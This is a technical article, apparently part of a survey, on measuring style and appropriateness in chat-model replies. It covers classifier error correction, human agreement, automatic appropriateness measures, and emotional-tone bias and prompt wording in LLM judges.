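The difference arises because there are more informal replies to mislabel when few replies are formal. With these error rates, the classifier overestimates the formal share when the true figure is below about 67%, so a weak prompt will tend to look better than it is. Above that figure it underestimates the share, and a very strong prompt will tend to look slightly worse than it is.

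The prompt effect is less vulnerable. If the error rates are the same for both requests, the false positives cancel in the subtraction, leaving

observed prompt effect = (q − f) × true prompt effect

The classifier's mistakes then shrink the observed effect but don't create one where none exists. If Chen's classifier had the same error rates as Yu and colleagues' English-only classifier, Vicuna-7B's observed effect of 61 points would correspond to a true effect of about 72. With the multilingual classifier, q − f is zero, so the observed prompt effect would be zero for every model, and the corrected share couldn't be calculated because that would require dividing by zero.

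*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the same quantity, q − f, to describe how trustworthy a judge is. Statisticians call it Youden's J and usually write it as the accuracy on one label plus the accuracy on the other, minus 1. The prompt effect has the same form, but it measures how closely the classifier's labels follow the requested styles rather than the true ones.

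### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if the classifier's error rates are the same on the replies as on the test texts used to measure them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the classifier must be equally good at recognising formal texts in both sets, and equally good at recognising informal texts in both. The proportion of formal texts can differ between the sets.

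This is doubtful for chat replies. Rao and Tetreault removed questions from their collection, along with sentences of fewer than five words or more than 25. "No, I don't smoke", one of the replies on Chen's rating screen, has four words. A reply to the news about the taxi strike is quite likely to contain a question, and current chat models often write several paragraphs. The other collection used for Chen's classifier adds variety with sentences from news, emails and blogs, but it doesn't include conversations with chat models.

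Suppose 20% of a model's replies are formal, and the classifier's false-positive rate is 9.7% on the test texts but 40% on the replies, because the model's casual replies still have tidy sentences. The classifier will label 0.20 × 0.952 + 0.80 × 0.40, or 51%, of the replies formal. Correcting this count with the error rates from the test texts gives 48%, which is still far above the true 20%.

The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. When Chen asked LLaMA-7B for informal replies, the classifier labelled 5.8% of them formal. Putting the English-only classifier's error rates into the formula gives a true share of about −5%. This isn't surprising, because Chen used a different classifier. A negative share is a useful sign that the error rates are the wrong ones, and rounding it up to zero hides the mistake.

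Fiedler documents a real case in which the correction made the estimate worse. LLM judges assessed whether two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered biology exam questions correctly. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the whole 95% confidence interval put Qwen ahead.

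The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). The correction divides by J, so when J is small, any mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result. The judge was marking correctness, not style, but a formality classifier could easily have the same problem with two models that write differently. Its error rates could even differ between one model's formal and informal replies, and then the false positives would no longer cancel in the prompt effect.

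The remedy is to have people label some of the actual replies, as Hugging Face also advises users of SiEBERT. How many labels are needed depends on the classifier. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the classifier correctly classifies 90% of texts that have the quality being measured and 70% of those that don't, and it finds the quality in 30% of the test set. Getting the confidence interval below ten percentage points then takes about 200 human labels. Measuring the error rates separately for each combination of two models and two styles could mean labelling 800 replies.

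At that point it may be simpler to drop the classifier and count the human labels. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction helps, assuming that machine labels are free and unlimited. A classifier that is equally accurate on both labels must be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected count to be more precise than a count of the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on human preferences between chat replies, although one was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

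Fiedler prefers a different correction, which starts from the human-labelled share for each model and uses the classifier only to adjust it. If the classifier is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the result stays close to the human figure. In the biology test, this correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8.

### Whether people agree with the labels

Chen had four people rate the style of replies from 0 to 100. They rated replies by four of the models to 100 messages, 50 from each collection. Their average ratings can be set beside the classifier's style accuracy for the same models, averaged over both collections:

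| Model | Formal: people's rating | Formal: style accuracy | Informal: people's rating | Informal: style accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53 | 18% | 43 | 88% |
| LLaMA-13B | 57 | 22% | 52 | 89% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73 | 81% | 72 | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 69 | 82% | 67 | 73% |

A rating of 53 and a style accuracy of 53% mean different things, so only the order of the models can be compared. For formal replies, people and the classifier both rank the two Vicuna models above the two LLaMA models. For informal replies, the classifier ranks the LLaMA models first, while people rank them last.

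A likely explanation is that many of LLaMA's replies had no strong style. The classifier had only two labels, so it had to call a reply informal if it wasn't formal enough. The human raters could give a bland reply a middle score, and apparently they often did. If so, LLaMA-7B's 94.2% on DailyDialog mostly shows that its replies were not formal, rather than that it wrote informally on request.

Chen also calculated the correlation between the classifier's and the raters' scores for individual replies. It averaged 0.27, ranging from 0.17 for positive replies to 0.37 for formal ones. Chen calls the agreement "fair but not very good" and suggests that the models may have understood the styles differently from the classifier. But this would not explain the low correlation, since the raters and the classifier scored the same replies. If a model misunderstood "formal" and wrote something casual,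 both should have given it a low score for formality.

Part of the explanation may be that each correlation behind this average covers only four replies. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and follow a bell curve, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so half of all messages would show a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 by chance. Averaging over 100 messages removes most of this noise, leaving a margin of roughly 0.06 either way. The average of 0.27 is therefore probably not due to chance, but the correlation for any single message means almost nothing.

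Yes-or-no labels also carry very little information about four replies, and averaging can't fix that. Suppose people rate the formality of four replies at 80, 60, 40 and 20. If the classifier labels the top two formal and the others informal, the correlation is 0.89. Swapping the labels of the middle two lowers it to 0.45. If all four replies get the same label, the correlation is undefined because the labels don't vary.

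That last situation must have been common if Chen used the labels. On DailyDialog, the classifier labelled 88% to 95% of each model's replies informal when Chen asked for informality. If the four models' results were independent, all four replies would get the same label for about 74% of the messages. If Chen used the classifier's probabilities instead, he could usually compute a correlation, but it would often depend on tiny differences between replies that the classifier scored as almost equally informal.

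The raters had instructions to avoid ties, and Chen told them that even an extra exclamation mark could justify a higher positivity score. These instructions produce differences in the human scores that a two-label classifier cannot match, so a correlation of 0.27 probably understates how well the classifier separates clearly formal replies from those that clearly are not.

In Lai and colleagues' results for rewrites, classifier scores matched human ratings more closely for whole systems than for single sentences. They collected human ratings for 640 sentences by eight rewriting systems and compared them with the scores of their best classifier. When they averaged the scores for each system first, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.97. When they compared individual sentences, using a version of Kendall's tau, it was 0.42. The two figures use different formulas, but a gap is expected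 because errors on single sentences tend to average out over a system's output. The human raters were not very consistent about style either. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same sentence was 0.52 for style, compared with 0.86 for whether the meaning had survived.

A classifier may be good enough to rank models but still unreliable for judging a single reply. Its rankings may also be less reliable when the models are close. In Lai and colleagues' data, agreement between the classifier and the raters fell when they compared only the best systems. A developer choosing between two good style prompts faces much the same problem.

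## Appropriateness: does the reply suit the conversation?

A model that answered every message with "lol whatever" would score close to 100% on style accuracy for informality, because a style classifier doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense. Researchers therefore need a second measure, appropriateness.

Roy and colleagues define appropriateness as the coherence of a reply with the previous turns of the conversation. Chen defines it more broadly, to include fluency and accuracy, and gives the human raters example scores for replies to the message about the taxi strike. "Let's go shopping" gets 0 out of 100, and "That is unfortunate. What is the reason for the strike?" gets 100. "I'm sorry to hear that" gets only 50, because it adds no question, suggestion or comment. This standard also rewards replies that keep the conversation going, so a model could lose marks for obeying a request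 to be brief.

Appropriateness overlaps with fluency, factual correctness and content preservation, but a reply can pass any one of these tests and fail another:

| Reply | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's go shopping." | Fluency | Appropriateness |
| "Oh no. Why they strike?" | Appropriateness | Fluency |
| "What a shame. The trains aren't running either." | Appropriateness | Factual correctness, if the trains are running |
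| "I am happy to hear that. Can I get your insurance number?" | Content preservation | Appropriateness |
| "Can I get my insurance number?" | Appropriateness | Content preservation |

The first three replies answer the message about the strike, and the second and third are invented. The last two are rewrites by Roy and colleagues of "What is your insurance number?", the question to the customer who has had an accident. Roy and colleagues count the last one as appropriate because an agent could plausibly ask for a number at that point, though a customer would probably find the wording odd.

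The reply about the trains shows why factual correctness needs a separate check. It would suit the conversation even if it were false, and the conversation doesn't show whether it is true. Chen asks raters to consider accuracy as part of appropriateness, but a rater who sees only one message and one reply can rarely judge accuracy.

Evaluations of rewrites can score these qualities separately. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), a system rewrites neutral sentences in a character's voice. A judge gives each result separate scores from 1 to 5 for keeping the original intent, fitting the dialogue and sounding like the character.

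### Stronger style, worse fit

In 2023, Roy and colleagues found that the rewrites with the strongest style tended to suit the conversation least. They gave two models, GPT-NeoX and Bloom, different amounts of the conversation to restyle at once: the agent's line alone, a segment of two turns, or a segment of four or five turns. Three professional linguists then ranked the versions of each line, once for style and once for appropriateness. Roy and colleagues converted the ranks to a scale on which 1 is best:

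| Text given to the model | GPT-NeoX, style | GPT-NeoX, appropriateness | Bloom, style | Bloom, appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original line) | 0.290 | 0.991 | 0.241 | 0.995 |
| The line alone | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.951 |
| Two turns | 0.805 | 0.988 | 0.791 | 0.971 |
| Four or five turns | 0.695 | 0.980 | 0.650 | 0.971 |

In one of their examples, a customer asks when new cards for a son will arrive, and the agent offers to check. The target style is that of the Chipotle agents, who apologise a lot. Given the agent's line alone, Bloom opens with "I'm sorry to hear that", although there is nothing to apologise for. That reply gets the top score for style and 0 for appropriateness. Given two turns, Bloom writes "Oh, I will check on that for you", which gets 0.72 for style and 1 for appropriateness.

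The averages make the trade-off look more general than it is. Most of GPT-NeoX's loss of appropriateness comes from turning a chatbot's lines into Chipotle's style. The score for restyling single lines was 0.481 in that direction and averaged 0.914 in the other three. Bloom, the larger model, lost very little in any direction.

The scores for four or five turns may also be too high. With that much text, the models sometimes wrote lines unrelated to the original, and Roy and colleagues removed those least similar to it before the linguists saw them. The linguists saw only the customer's previous turn, so they could not tell whether a reply contradicted something said before that.

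The unchanged lines score highest on appropriateness. Leaving a line unchanged is very likely to keep it appropriate, so a high score means little unless the style has changed too.

### Four automatic measures

Only people judged appropriateness in this experiment, because Roy and colleagues thought it was hard to measure automatically. Chen tried four automatic measures in *LMStyle Benchmark* and compared each with human ratings.

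Two of the measures, BLEU and Sentence-BERT, compare the model's reply with a reference, the reply that followed in the collection of conversations. BLEU compares word sequences, and Sentence-BERT compares meanings. Both penalise a good reply that differs from the reference. Suppose the reference reply to the strike message is "Then I'll have to walk to work". The reply "That is unfortunate. What is the reason for the strike?" is just as good, but it has a different meaning and shares almost no words with the reference.

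The other two need no reference. Chen asked ChatGPT to score the appropriateness of each reply from 0 to 100, given only the message and the reply. Chen also used a referee model, Bloom-7b1, to measure how predictable the reply was after the message. For a reply of T tokens, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

NLL = −(1/T) × [ln p(r₁ | m) + ln p(r₂ | m, r₁) + … + ln p(r_T | m, r₁, …)]

where each p is the probability that the referee gives to the next token of the reply. Dividing by T keeps long replies from being penalised for their length. The final score is 100/NLL, so that higher is better.

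Suppose the reply is "That is unfortunate", and the referee gives its three words probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.04. Their negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.22, which average 2.61, and the score is 100/2.61, or about 38. If the reply were "That is rubbish" and the last word had a probability of 0.01, the score would be about 33. The second reply scores lower because its last word is less predictable, even though both replies suit the message.

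This measure is closely related to perplexity (e raised to the power of the NLL), the usual stand-in for fluency, except that the referee is given the user's message first. "Let's go shopping" is fairly predictable English, but it should be less so after news of a taxi strike.

Predictability is still an imperfect substitute for appropriateness. A reply that repeats the user's message would probably score well, since language models are good at predicting repeated text. The score also has no upper limit. For example, a reply whose tokens averaged a probability of 90% would get about 950. Chen warns that a referee may give higher scores to models similar to itself, so Chen left Bloom-based models out of the benchmark.

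### How well the measures agree with people

The people who rated style in Chen's experiment also rated appropriateness, for the same replies by four models. These are the Pearson correlations between their ratings and each measure, calculated in the same way as the ones for style:

| Measure | Formal | Informal | Positive | Negative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
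| Sentence-BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ChatGPT score | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Referee score (100/NLL) | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

BLEU is useless for measuring appropriateness here, since its overall correlation is practically zero and its correlation for formal replies is negative. The references may be part of the problem, because many are casual and a good formal reply would share few words with them.

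The referee has the highest overall correlation, but its lead over ChatGPT could be due to chance. Each overall figure averages about 400 correlations, each based on only four replies, so random variation could move it by about 0.03 in either direction. Chen also points out that ChatGPT often gives the same score to replies that differ slightly, while the human raters had instructions to avoid ties. Chen keeps both measures in the benchmark.

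None of the four is accurate enough to judge a single reply, and even averages can mislead. Across formal and informal replies, people gave Vicuna-7B an average of 64 and LLaMA-7B an average of 50, while ChatGPT rated them almost equally, at 86.2 and 86.7.

Later evaluations have given the judge a more specific task. In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026), three judge models receive the whole conversation so far and rate a reply's relevance, naturalness, appropriateness and consistency with the speaker's role. They then receive the next part of the real conversation and rate whether the reply fits that too. This second step can catch a reply that gets the situation wrong, but it partly brings back the problem with references. If the real conversation continued with "They want higher pay", then "Why are they striking?" would fit and "Maybe we can take the bus" would not, though both were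 reasonable replies at the time.

### The penalty on negative replies

Chen's ChatGPT scores fall sharply when the requested style is negative. For Vicuna-13B, people's average rating was 77.5 for positive replies and 71.1 for negative ones, a fall of about 6 points. ChatGPT's average fell from about 93 to 67, or 26 points. The other three models that people rated show the same pattern. These are the averages for all four models, over both collections of conversations:

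| Requested style | People | ChatGPT score | Referee score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 61 | 90 | 41 |
| Informal | 61 | 84 | 33 |
| Positive | 65 | 91 | 33 |
| Negative | 59 | 64 | 33 |

The fall of 27 points is especially large given how little ChatGPT's ratings varied otherwise. For positive replies, people's average ratings of the four models ranged from 55 to 78, while ChatGPT's ranged only from 89 to 93. Someone relying on ChatGPT's ratings would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters and that asking for negativity makes replies much less appropriate, whereas people's ratings suggest roughly the opposite.

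The referee does not similarly score negative replies lower, but it does score informal ones lower. Its average was 41 for formal replies and 33 for informal ones, while people rated the two the same. The referee's scores may be lower because slang and loose grammar are harder to predict. ChatGPT also scored informal replies lower, by about 6 points.

Results for one model that people did not rate suggest that ChatGPT was reacting to negativity in the replies. Ten of Chen's eleven models had ChatGPT scores at least 14 points lower when asked for negative replies than when asked for positive ones. The exception was RedPajama-7B-Instruct, whose score rose from 63 to 67. Its score changed little because it mostly ignored the request. The prompt effect was only about 9 points, and the sentiment classifier labelled most of its replies negative whichever style Chen asked for.

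This may not be a bias, because people rated replies to only 100 messages, the first 50 from each collection, while ChatGPT scored replies to 2,000. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between a fall of 6 points and one of 26. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 30 points, an average over 100 messages would be accurate to within about six points. But the first 50 messages are not a random sample, and the later ones may have been harder to answer negatively. Comparing both sets of scores on the same 100 messages would settle this, but Chen does not report ChatGPT's averages for them.

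Chen also told the human raters, but not ChatGPT, to ignore the style of the replies and cultural and social norms. ChatGPT's prompt did not include the style Chen had requested. Without their instructions, the human raters might have marked gloomy replies down too. The figures therefore show that ChatGPT penalised requested negativity more than these raters did, but not that it penalised it more than an ordinary user would.

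ChatGPT's scores also correlated least with people's for negative replies, at 0.15. A uniform penalty would not affect this correlation, so ChatGPT may have penalised some negative replies much more than others, perhaps the most negative ones. That would be harder to correct than a uniform penalty, because adding the same number of points to every negative score would fix the average but leave the replies in the wrong order.

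### Do newer judges have the same problem?

Chen's ChatGPT results are several years old, but judges still react to emotional tone. A survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), says that judges tend to favour cheerful or neutral replies over negative or fearful ones. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced a test for this bias that rewrites an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and checks whether the judge's verdict changes.

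Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran this test on judges including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges compared two answers to the same question, one clearer than the other. The order of the answers affected the 2026 judges much less than those of 2024, but emotional tone affected them at least as much. Tone also strongly affected typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

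*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported much less bias, but its test could detect only a preference for emotional answers, not a penalty. The test added emotion to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, so a judge that penalises emotion would still choose the better answer and appear unbiased. Emotional tone overturned 22.3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 5.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 8.3% of o4-mini's, which shows that the latter two seldom reward emotion. Lukassen and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the emotional tone on each answer in turn.

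Their results don't show how large the penalty on a negative chat reply would be today. Their questions were about mathematics and science, where a despairing tone is out of place, and they combined cheerful rewrites with sad, angry and fearful ones. They also note that the rewrites may have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable. A developer who wants a gloomy or blunt assistant should assume that a penalty is possible and compare the judge's scores for that style with people's scores.

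### Should the judge know which style was requested?

One response to the penalty is to tell the judge which style the developer requested, because it would otherwise count following the prompt as a fault. If the prompt asks for a negative reply to the strike, "That's terrible news. What are we going to do now?" is about as good as a reply can be. Marking it down for being negative makes a model that follows the prompt look worse than one that ignores it, as RedPajama-7B-Instruct did. Telling the judge would also bring its task closer to that of Chen's raters, who were told to disregard style.

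The argument against telling the judge which style the developer requested is that the user never sees the request. Suppose a user writes, "I passed my driving test!" and the assistant answers, "Great, one more bad driver on the road." A judge that knows about the negative prompt may give this reply full marks, but the user will still be hurt. Appropriateness scores are supposed to detect styles that don't suit the conversation, and they can't if the judge excuses anything the developer asked for.

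Telling the judge may also blur the line between the two scores, because it may start rewarding a reply for having the style. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, the prompt for scoring quality does this deliberately. It names the requested style and asks for a single score from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and adherence to the style. The resulting score is hard to interpret. Adding a system prompt raised the model's style accuracy from 0 to almost 100%, yet this score fell slightly. Either style counted for very little, or the styled replies lost more on the other qualities than the difference suggests. (A third possibility is that Xu and Sheng named no style when they scored the original model.)

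A judge prompt that names the style is better for comparing two models' attempts at a negative reply, while one that omits it is better for deciding whether users should receive negative replies at all. Running both in separate requests costs little, and a person should read any reply that passes only when the prompt names the style.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) make a related argument in *Mind the Style Gap* about measuring whether a rewrite preserves content. Changing the style changes the words, so a measure that compares a rewrite with its original must allow for the requested change. Otherwise it will count a successful change of style as a loss of content.

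Many common measures do not allow for this, yet they had correlated well with human ratings in earlier studies. Pauli and colleagues argue that this was because, in the test data, rewrites that kept the content also tended to stay close to the original wording, so a measure of similar wording seemed to work. They therefore built a test with two rewrites of each sentence. The first changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and the second stays closer to the original but contains an error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the first rewrite describes the "Great Presidents" strengthening "important ties over lunch", while the second describes the Chinese president enjoying lunches with the Brazilian first lady.

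On earlier data, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of content averaged 0.57. On the new test it was −0.17, and on the part about sentiment it was −0.82. A large Llama 3 model, prompted to take the change of style into account, reached 0.82 on the whole test. The test is deliberately difficult for measures like BLEU, because the rewrites with correct content have the most new wording. It therefore exaggerates how badly these measures would do on ordinary rewrites, but it shows that a high correlation with human ratings can depend on which texts are tested.

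The argument applies only partly to replies. A rewrite should keep the original's content, so a measure that allows for the requested style avoids counting the style change as an error. But a reply may be inappropriate because of its style, and a measure that allows for the style would miss that.

### Passing both tests at once

A developer usually wants replies that have the requested style and also suit the conversation. Separate averages for style and appropriateness do not show how many replies do both. Suppose 80 of 100 replies have the style and 80 are appropriate. The share that pass both tests could be anywhere from 60%, if no reply fails both, to 80%, if the same 20 replies fail both. If the failures were independent, it would be about 64% (0.80 × 0.80).

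If a% of replies pass one test and b% pass the other, the percentage that pass both is at least a + b − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. For example, if 50% pass each test, anywhere from none to half of the replies could pass both.

The two extremes need different fixes. If the same 20 replies fail both tests, every reply that has the style is appropriate, and the developer should find out what is wrong with those 20 conversations. If no reply fails both, every reply that ignored the request is appropriate, but a quarter of the 80 that followed it are not. In that case, the style is probably making those replies inappropriate, and the prompt needs changing.

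Average scores for style and appropriateness can hide the fact that no single reply does well on both, as in one of Roy and colleagues' examples. A customer says that the purpose of an appointment is to check for cancer, and the agent has to ask for an email address. One restyled version, "What's your email address?", scores 0.33 for style and 1 for appropriateness. Another, which begins with "Perfect" and then asks for the address, scores 1 for style and 0.33 for appropriateness. Each score averages about 0.67 over the two versions.

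Averages on a scale of 0 to 100, like Chen's, are even less informative. An average of 67 could mean that every reply was mediocre, or that two-thirds were perfect and the rest were nonsense. Chen suggests that Falcon-7B-Instruct may emphasise style at the expense of appropriateness, because on the sentiment styles its style accuracy was higher than Falcon-7B's (88% compared with 82%) and its ChatGPT score was lower (51 compared with 74). But its ChatGPT score was also about 26 points lower on formality, where its prompt effect was only slightly larger than Falcon-7B's (9 points compared with 4), so something else was probably wrong with its replies. Scores for individual replies would show whether the strongly styled ones were the inappropriate ones.

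The better method is to score every reply on both qualities and count the replies that pass both:

share passing both = (1/n) × Σ 1[reply i has the style and is appropriate]

The developer should choose a pass mark for appropriateness before seeing the results, ideally by checking which scores people consider acceptable. ChatGPT gave LLaMA-7B's positive replies an average of about 90, but people gave them 55, so the average would pass a mark of 70 if ChatGPT did the scoring but not if people did.

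Scoring each reply on several qualities is already common. In *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026), a judge scores every styled reply in the training data for coherence with the context, relevance to the user's message, strength of style and fluency. It is important to keep each reply's scores together instead of averaging each quality across replies. A weighted total is no substitute, because it can hide a low score. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* combines its two stages as 0.6 × the average before seeing the continuation + 0.4 × the average after. A reply with averages of 5 and 2.5 gets a total of 4, and so does one with 3.5 and 4.75, although the first fits the rest of the conversation badly.

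Errors in either the style score or the appropriateness score affect the count of replies that pass both. If the judge fails a third of good negative replies because they are gloomy, no more than about 67% can pass both, however well the prompt works. Before using this count to compare a negative prompt with a positive one, a developer should check the judge against human appropriateness labels for some replies in each style, just as they would check a style classifier.

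## Language models as judges of style

A judge can assess style as well as appropriateness, so a developer doesn't have to find or train a classifier for every style. The developer describes the style in a sentence or a page, and the judge applies the description to each reply. The results depend heavily on what the developer asks the judge.

### Three ways to ask

Suppose a developer requests formal replies, and the user writes once more that the taxi drivers are on strike. With the style prompt, the model answers, "That is unfortunate. Do you know why they are striking?" Without it, the model answers, "That's unfortunate. Do you know why they're striking?" The prompt has removed two contractions and changed nothing else. A judge might respond to three different questions about these replies as follows (the answers are invented):

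| Question to the judge | Styled reply | Neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is this reply formal, yes or no? | Yes | Yes |
| How formal is this reply, from 1 to 7? | 5 | 4 |
| Which of these two replies is more formal? | Chosen | Not chosen |

The yes-or-no question misses the difference because both replies fall on the same side of the judge's threshold. It is still useful because the developer can count the answers like a classifier's labels and calculate style accuracy and the prompt effect. But a stricter judge might answer "no" to both, and style accuracy would drop from 100% to 0% for the same reply.

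A rating can show that one reply is slightly more formal than another, and an average over many replies can reveal a small shift. However, a judge that rates in whole numbers may give the same rating to two replies that differ by only two contractions. A rating of 5 also has no fixed meaning unless the instructions describe one, so ratings from different judges or different prompts are hard to compare.

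Having the judge choose between two replies is the most sensitive way to detect small differences, because the judge sees both texts and has to pick one. But the win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference. A prompt that only removed contractions could win 100% of comparisons, and so could one that produced "I regret to learn of this development." The win rate also doesn't show whether either reply is formal enough for a bank.

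### How well judges agree with people

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* compared a classifier and two judges with human ratings of rewritten sentences. Some rewrites reversed the sentiment of a sentence in English, Hindi or Bengali, while others removed toxic language from a sentence in English or Hindi, a task called detoxification. The judges were GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Each rated the change of style from 1 to 5 and also gave a separate yes-or-no verdict. These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings:

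| Method | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, rating | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes or no | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

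GPT-4 agreed with people far better than the classifier did in every column. On sentiment, the finer scale explains little of this lead, since GPT-4 reached 0.89 in English with only two possible answers. Using the classifier's probability instead of its label also left its correlation at 0.51. But GPT-4 also had the advantage of instructions that included the intended direction of the change and the original sentence, whereas a judge of styled replies has no original.

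Whether ratings or yes-or-no questions work better depends on the judge. GPT-4 did best with ratings, especially on detoxification, while Llama did better with yes-or-no questions. In Hindi and Bengali, Llama's sentiment ratings had a slight negative correlation with people's ratings. The scale measured how far the sentiment had moved from the original, and judging that may have been too complicated for a small model from 2024.

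A judge that assesses style well may be mediocre at assessing other qualities. On content preservation in the English sentiment rewrites, GPT-4's Pearson correlation was only 0.42, below the 0.54 of cosine similarity, which measures how close the numerical representations of two texts are. GPT-4 did better on Kendall's tau, scoring 0.35 against 0.22 for cosine similarity. A few rewrites that lost almost all their content could explain the reversal, because extreme values affect Pearson correlation much more than tau. On fluency, GPT-4's Pearson correlation was 0.43.

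All of these texts were rewrites, and there is much less evidence about replies. The closest test is by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, whose judges compared two models' answers to programming problems from the viewpoint of a particular user. Judges and people agreed 88% of the time on which answer had the more suitable tone and style, which was better than on most of the other qualities. The figure for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.75:

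kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.52, an observed agreement of 0.88 gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.75. This is encouraging, but suiting a programmer's taste is different from following a request for formality.

*ConvoDrift* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge of whole conversations. The model labelled whether the tone changed and in which direction. Its kappa with the majority vote of human annotators was 0.89 for the change and 0.93 for the direction. Noticing that a conversation has turned hostile is probably easier than deciding how formal one polite reply is.

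Yang and colleagues analysed papers on text generation and found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language model as a judge explicitly validated it against human judgement (cited in Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*).

### Formality in four languages

A judge that works in English may work much less well in another language. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, had GPT-4o-mini score formality from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). The texts were completions of openings such as "In my opinion, the movie was", written by a model whose activations the researchers had altered to make it more or less formal. In each of four languages, a fluent speaker rated 30 completions. For English and Hebrew, the researchers also report how well human raters agreed with each other:

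| Language | Correlation between judge and person | Correlation between people |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.80 | not reported |
| English | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hebrew | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.37 | not reported |

These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 texts per language. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.88 for English and from about 0.01 to 0.64 for Russian. The judge is probably worse in Russian, where it could be anything from nearly useless to fairly good.

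In both languages for which Kialy and colleagues report human agreement, people agreed with each other more closely than the judge agreed with a person, although the paper describes the judge's agreement as within the range of variation between people. The judge's average score was within 0.10 of the human average in all four languages with human ratings, so it may be adequate for measuring an average shift in formality. They also used the judge for Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic without human ratings, and acknowledge that it may apply Western ideas of formality to these languages.

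GPT-4's agreement on sentiment fell much less between languages, from 0.92 in English to 0.82 in Bengali. The comparison is rough because the two judges are different models, but what counts as formal may well vary more between languages than what counts as positive. A developer whose assistant replies in Russian should test the judge on Russian replies.

### How the wording decides the result

Xu and Sheng's judge, which returns "no" only when the style is clearly missing, would probably pass both replies about the strike as formal, since neither is clearly informal. The style prompt would then get a perfect score for removing two contractions. If the judge returned "yes" only when the style was clearly present, both replies might fail.

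Some of the sample replies that Xu and Sheng print could pass under such a rule. The optimistic one begins, "I'm LLaMA, a large language model", and continues in much the same tone as an ordinary chatbot introducing itself. The concise one has 73 words, although their prompt for that style sets a limit of 50. It would fail a word count, but a judge looking for a clear lack of concision might pass it.

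Their quality score isn't an independent check, because style is one of the five things it covers. If the judge scores each of the five out of 10 and averages them, a reply that gets 1 for style and 7 for everything else averages 5.8. If a style prompt raised the style score to 10 and lowered each of the others to 4.75, the average would still be 5.8, even though the reply had become much less helpful and accurate. Detail is another of the five, so a concise reply is at a disadvantage even when the developer asked for concision.

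For PsPLUG, their system for imitating a user's writing, Song and colleagues described each point on a five-point rating scale for each of four styles. In the rubric for "concise and formal", a text gets 1 if it is casual, rambling or imprecise, 3 if it is generally formal but has some casual phrases or mild repetition, and 5 if it is consistently formal, precise and brief. The judge must write feedback before giving the score and must ignore whether the text is factually correct. It might give the neutral reply about the strike a 4 for its contractions and the styled one a 5, and anyone who disagreed could point to the relevant line of the rubric.

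The rubric still combines two qualities, so a score of 2 could mean that a text is formal but rambling, or brief but chatty. The judge also receives a reference answer that supposedly deserves a 5. In the test on reworded tweets, the correct answer for other measurements was the user's original tweet. If the judge received that tweet as its reference, its example of a 5 was a text that nobody had tried to write formally.

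The judge's average style scores for 20 combinations of five systems and four styles had a correlation of 0.86 with people's. Agreement on single texts can be much lower, as Lai and colleagues found for rewrites. Part of the correlation may also reflect that some styles are harder than others, since people and the judge both scored concise texts higher than critical ones.

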